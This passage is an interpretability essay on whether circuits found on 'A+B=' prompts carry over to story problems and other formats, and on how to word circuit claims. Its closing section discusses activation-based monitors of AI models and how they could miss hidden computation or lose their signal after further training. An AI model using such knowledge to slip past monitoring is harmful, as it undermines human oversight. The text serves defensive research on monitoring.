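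One objection is that the stricter search may keep connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. This may be partly right, but if the claim is about how this particular model does the task, a circuit that matches more of the model's behaviour is better evidence than one that only produces the right name. Even the stricter circuits differ a good deal, so the objection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

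A circuit can match a model's probabilities on average and still make different mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that circuits with high faithfulness can reproduce the model's errors poorly, including circuits trained to match its full output. Errors would be a good test of arithmetic circuits because GPT-J's wrong answers are often exactly 10 too low or too high. If two circuits both add correctly where GPT-J does, but only one also makes these errors on the same prompts as GPT-J, that one is the better candidate for the method GPT-J uses.

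One can also remove a circuit and search the rest of the model for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for the concept of animacy. In all four models, the best circuits from the second search had faithfulness near zero, so the method found no strong, compact backup. The paper notes that finding one might require a different search objective, other prompts or a much larger set of connections. The same experiment on "A+B=" would show whether a model has a backup addition circuit, and running any backup on stories would show whether the first search had picked the less general circuit.

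### A circuit for every prompt

Circuit searches usually average over hundreds of prompts, which can hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model.

They start with an attention head's score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$, before it becomes a weight. The score can be written as a sum over channels:

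$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are a pair of directions fixed by the head's weights, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that channel. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to $s$ falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections, and the method then repeats this for the attention heads that wrote them.

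Franco and colleagues applied this to Mary-and-John prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings. Even the kind of prompt change that affected the circuits depended on the model. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

GPT-2's two clusters shared many signals, and differed most clearly in those reaching one head that copies the answer to the output. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automatic procedure labelled as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the copying head relied on more general cues about repetition and structure. The labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them, but the signals differ whatever they are called.

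This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who also found that GPT-2 can have different circuits for the two name orders. It is also another reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a list of shared heads. In a multilingual version of the task, the model reused components across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but many signals were specific to one language. Similarly, a model could use the same head to fetch 42 from "42+20=" and from a story, but find the number by different cues in each case.

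The method could test that directly by showing which signals make the heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3 8B attend to "42" or to "cookies". It couldn't show how the model adds the numbers, because it doesn't trace what causes an MLP's output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also warns that a circuit can match the model on one prompt and compute a very different function everywhere else, so clusters of many prompts are more informative than any one trace.

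### A circuit that does carry over

A circuit found on one template can also work elsewhere. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia 1B predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the final token, and eight neurons at that token that affect which verb the model predicts.

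They measured the model's preference as $G$, the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Necessity is the share of $G$ that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they insert activations from the matching sentence with "keys":

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{key}}} \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{keys}}}$$

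On the original template, $G$ is 3.48. Using averages lowers it by 2.72 to 0.76, so necessity is 2.72/3.48 = 78%. The swap lowers it by 5.77 to −2.29, while a real change of subject lowers it by 6.96 to −3.48, so sufficiency is 5.77/6.96 = 83%.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and prepositional phrase (used in the search) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause ("the boy who likes the dogs") | 86% | 89% |
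| Object relative clause ("the boy whom the dogs like") | 76% | 80% |
| Subject only | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia result is especially useful because those 80 sentences don't follow a template. None of the arithmetic studies measures its whole circuit on ordinary text in this way. But the circuit fails when the researchers append an adverb, and activations from the simplest sentences have only weak effects in other templates. Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism, since another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

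Agreement may transfer better because the head only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural, while addition requires two numbers and an operation. A single direction in the head's output accounts for nearly all of its effect. The agreement test also follows the subject wherever it appears in the sentence, while AF1 fixes the layers in which information can move. But the agreement templates all pose the same grammatical problem in English, so they are closer to rewording an addition prompt as "The sum of 42 and 20 is" than to turning it into a story about cookies. AF1 also transfers well to rewordings of that first kind.

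### Three accounts of scope

Suppose a researcher finds circuit C on prompts of the form "A+B=" and writes "the model adds with circuit C". Three recent papers suggest different ways to decide how broad that claim should be.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a finding about one model should hold for another. Prompts come up only in a footnote, but Trott's five kinds of correspondence can be adapted to formats:

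| Correspondence | What it would mean for circuit C in stories |
|---|---|
| Functional | Parts of the model do the same job as in C |
| Positional | They do it in the same layers |
| Relational | They exchange information with the same other parts |
| Developmental | They begin to work at the same stage of training |
| Configurational | They use the same directions or shapes, such as circles for numbers |

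A mechanism can match in one respect but not in another. Trott compared attention heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged at about the same stage of training in every run, but often in different layers. In Llama 3 8B, probes can first decode the answer at the same layer for symbols and stories, so the two formats match in position. AF1's failure to transfer casts doubt mainly on the relational match.

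Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind that is strictly necessary. On that view, "the model adds with circuit C" could remain true of stories even if different neurons performed the same function there. But a researcher who names particular neurons is making a narrower claim, which also depends on which neurons perform the function.

To establish what an experiment entitles a researcher to claim, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to specify three things: the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For circuit C, the quantity might be how much the score for the right answer falls on "A+B=" prompts, and the intervention might be replacing everything outside C with averages. The remaining explanations would include every other circuit that scores as well on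 the same test.

The claim "the model adds with circuit C" goes beyond the evidence because it drops the restriction to "A+B=" and suggests that C is the only circuit. It may also imply that the model needs C, when keeping C intact has shown only that C is enough. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the experiments showed. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of wrong results.

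They also argue that showing a part was necessary on a particular prompt requires stronger, counterfactual evidence, which interpretability studies rarely have. This seems too strict for a neural network, because a researcher can run the same prompt again without the part. It is still difficult to decide what else should stay fixed, such as whether to let later layers compensate for the loss.

Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism as something researchers work out by revising their claims. They separate several steps that the sentence about circuit C runs together:

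- whether the model uses information that a probe can read, such as 62;
- what operation a part performs, beyond the fact that removing it does damage;
- how the parts depend on one another;
- what stays the same when the conditions change.

They also ask researchers to treat the choice of unit (neuron, circuit or pattern across many neurons) as a hypothesis. A failed transfer is then a reason to check whether something at another level stays the same. For example, the exact route in AF1 may be specific to direct sums, while the late calculation is common to sums and stories.

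A description can be so vague that no failed transfer would contradict it. For example, "the model gathers the numbers and combines them" would fit almost every result in this field. A more abstract claim is useful only if it makes a prediction that could turn out false. The claim that Llama 3.1 8B solves calendar questions by addition is testable because it predicts that patching "six months after August" into a sum will produce 14.

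Trott's list is the most useful of the three for describing a partial match, and Joshi and colleagues' approach is the best for avoiding overstatement of that match. Hu and colleagues help most with deciding what to try next, which the other two don't address.

### How to word the claim

There is a good case that a circuit tied to one template explains a model's behavior on a dataset rather than an ability. People who say a model can add expect it to add 42 and 20 in a story as well as after a plus sign. The full model does this, but AF1 fails on almost every story problem, so it leaves out part of what an explanation of addition should cover.

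A narrow result can be sound if the claim is equally narrow, and it can lead to something more general. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons from "a+b=" prompts and then showed that the same neurons matter for months, weekdays and hours. These neurons would have been harder to find by starting with stories, where the model must also identify the relevant numbers and the operation to apply. The narrow template is a reasonable place to begin, provided the researcher doesn't name the first circuit found there after the general ability.

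The wording should then depend on what the tests found:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| C works on "A+B=", with no other format tested | "C is enough to reproduce most of the model's preference for the right answer on 'A+B=' prompts in this number range." |
| C works on direct rewordings but fails on stories the model can solve | "C is enough for sums stated directly. Under this ablation, it is not enough for stories." |
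| Only the late part of C works on stories | "Symbols and stories share late components. The route by which numbers reach them may differ." |
| Circuits found on each format also work on the other | "C is one of at least two circuits that are enough for both formats." |
| Each circuit fails on the other format under several ablations, and repeated searches agree | "The model probably uses different mechanisms for the two formats." |
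| Greater use of C goes with correct answers | "Use of C predicts success in this format." |
| The full model fails on the new format | "These prompts don't show whether C transfers." |

Before writing that the model "uses" C in a format, a researcher should also remove C from the otherwise intact model and show that the model does worse in that format. Without this test, the researcher can't rule out that C does the task only when the rest of the model is removed. The doubled names in the Mary-and-John task showed how an ablation can make a circuit look better than it is.

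The claim should also name the model. Llama 3 8B and GPT-J both seem to bring operands to the final token, but GPT-J loses a much larger share of its correct additions under a restriction like AF1. The claim "language models add with circuit C" would need evidence from many more models.

### Monitoring a model through a known circuit

These limits matter in practice if someone uses a circuit to monitor a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

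We may learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning as it does more of its thinking internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

A monitor might track addition neurons to detect sums a model doesn't write down. If researchers found those neurons only on "A+B=", a lack of activity during a story would be weak evidence that the model isn't adding, because it might be using other neurons. The monitor could also raise false alarms, since GPT-2's greater-than circuit is active in some sentences that call for a smaller number.

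A monitor can work without a complete explanation, however, as long as it has a signal that reliably appears when the model performs the calculation and rarely appears otherwise. Neurons that the model uses for sums in symbols, stories and code would therefore be a better choice than AF1's route from the operands to the final token, even though they explain less of the process. The researchers would need to measure missed sums and false alarms separately for each format, because a good average could hide a format in which the monitor misses nearly every sum.

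They would also need to repeat those tests after further training. In Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about singular and plural early in training. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so the change was hard to detect from the model's behaviour. A monitor attached only to the main early head would have lost most of the signal while the model still chose the right verb.
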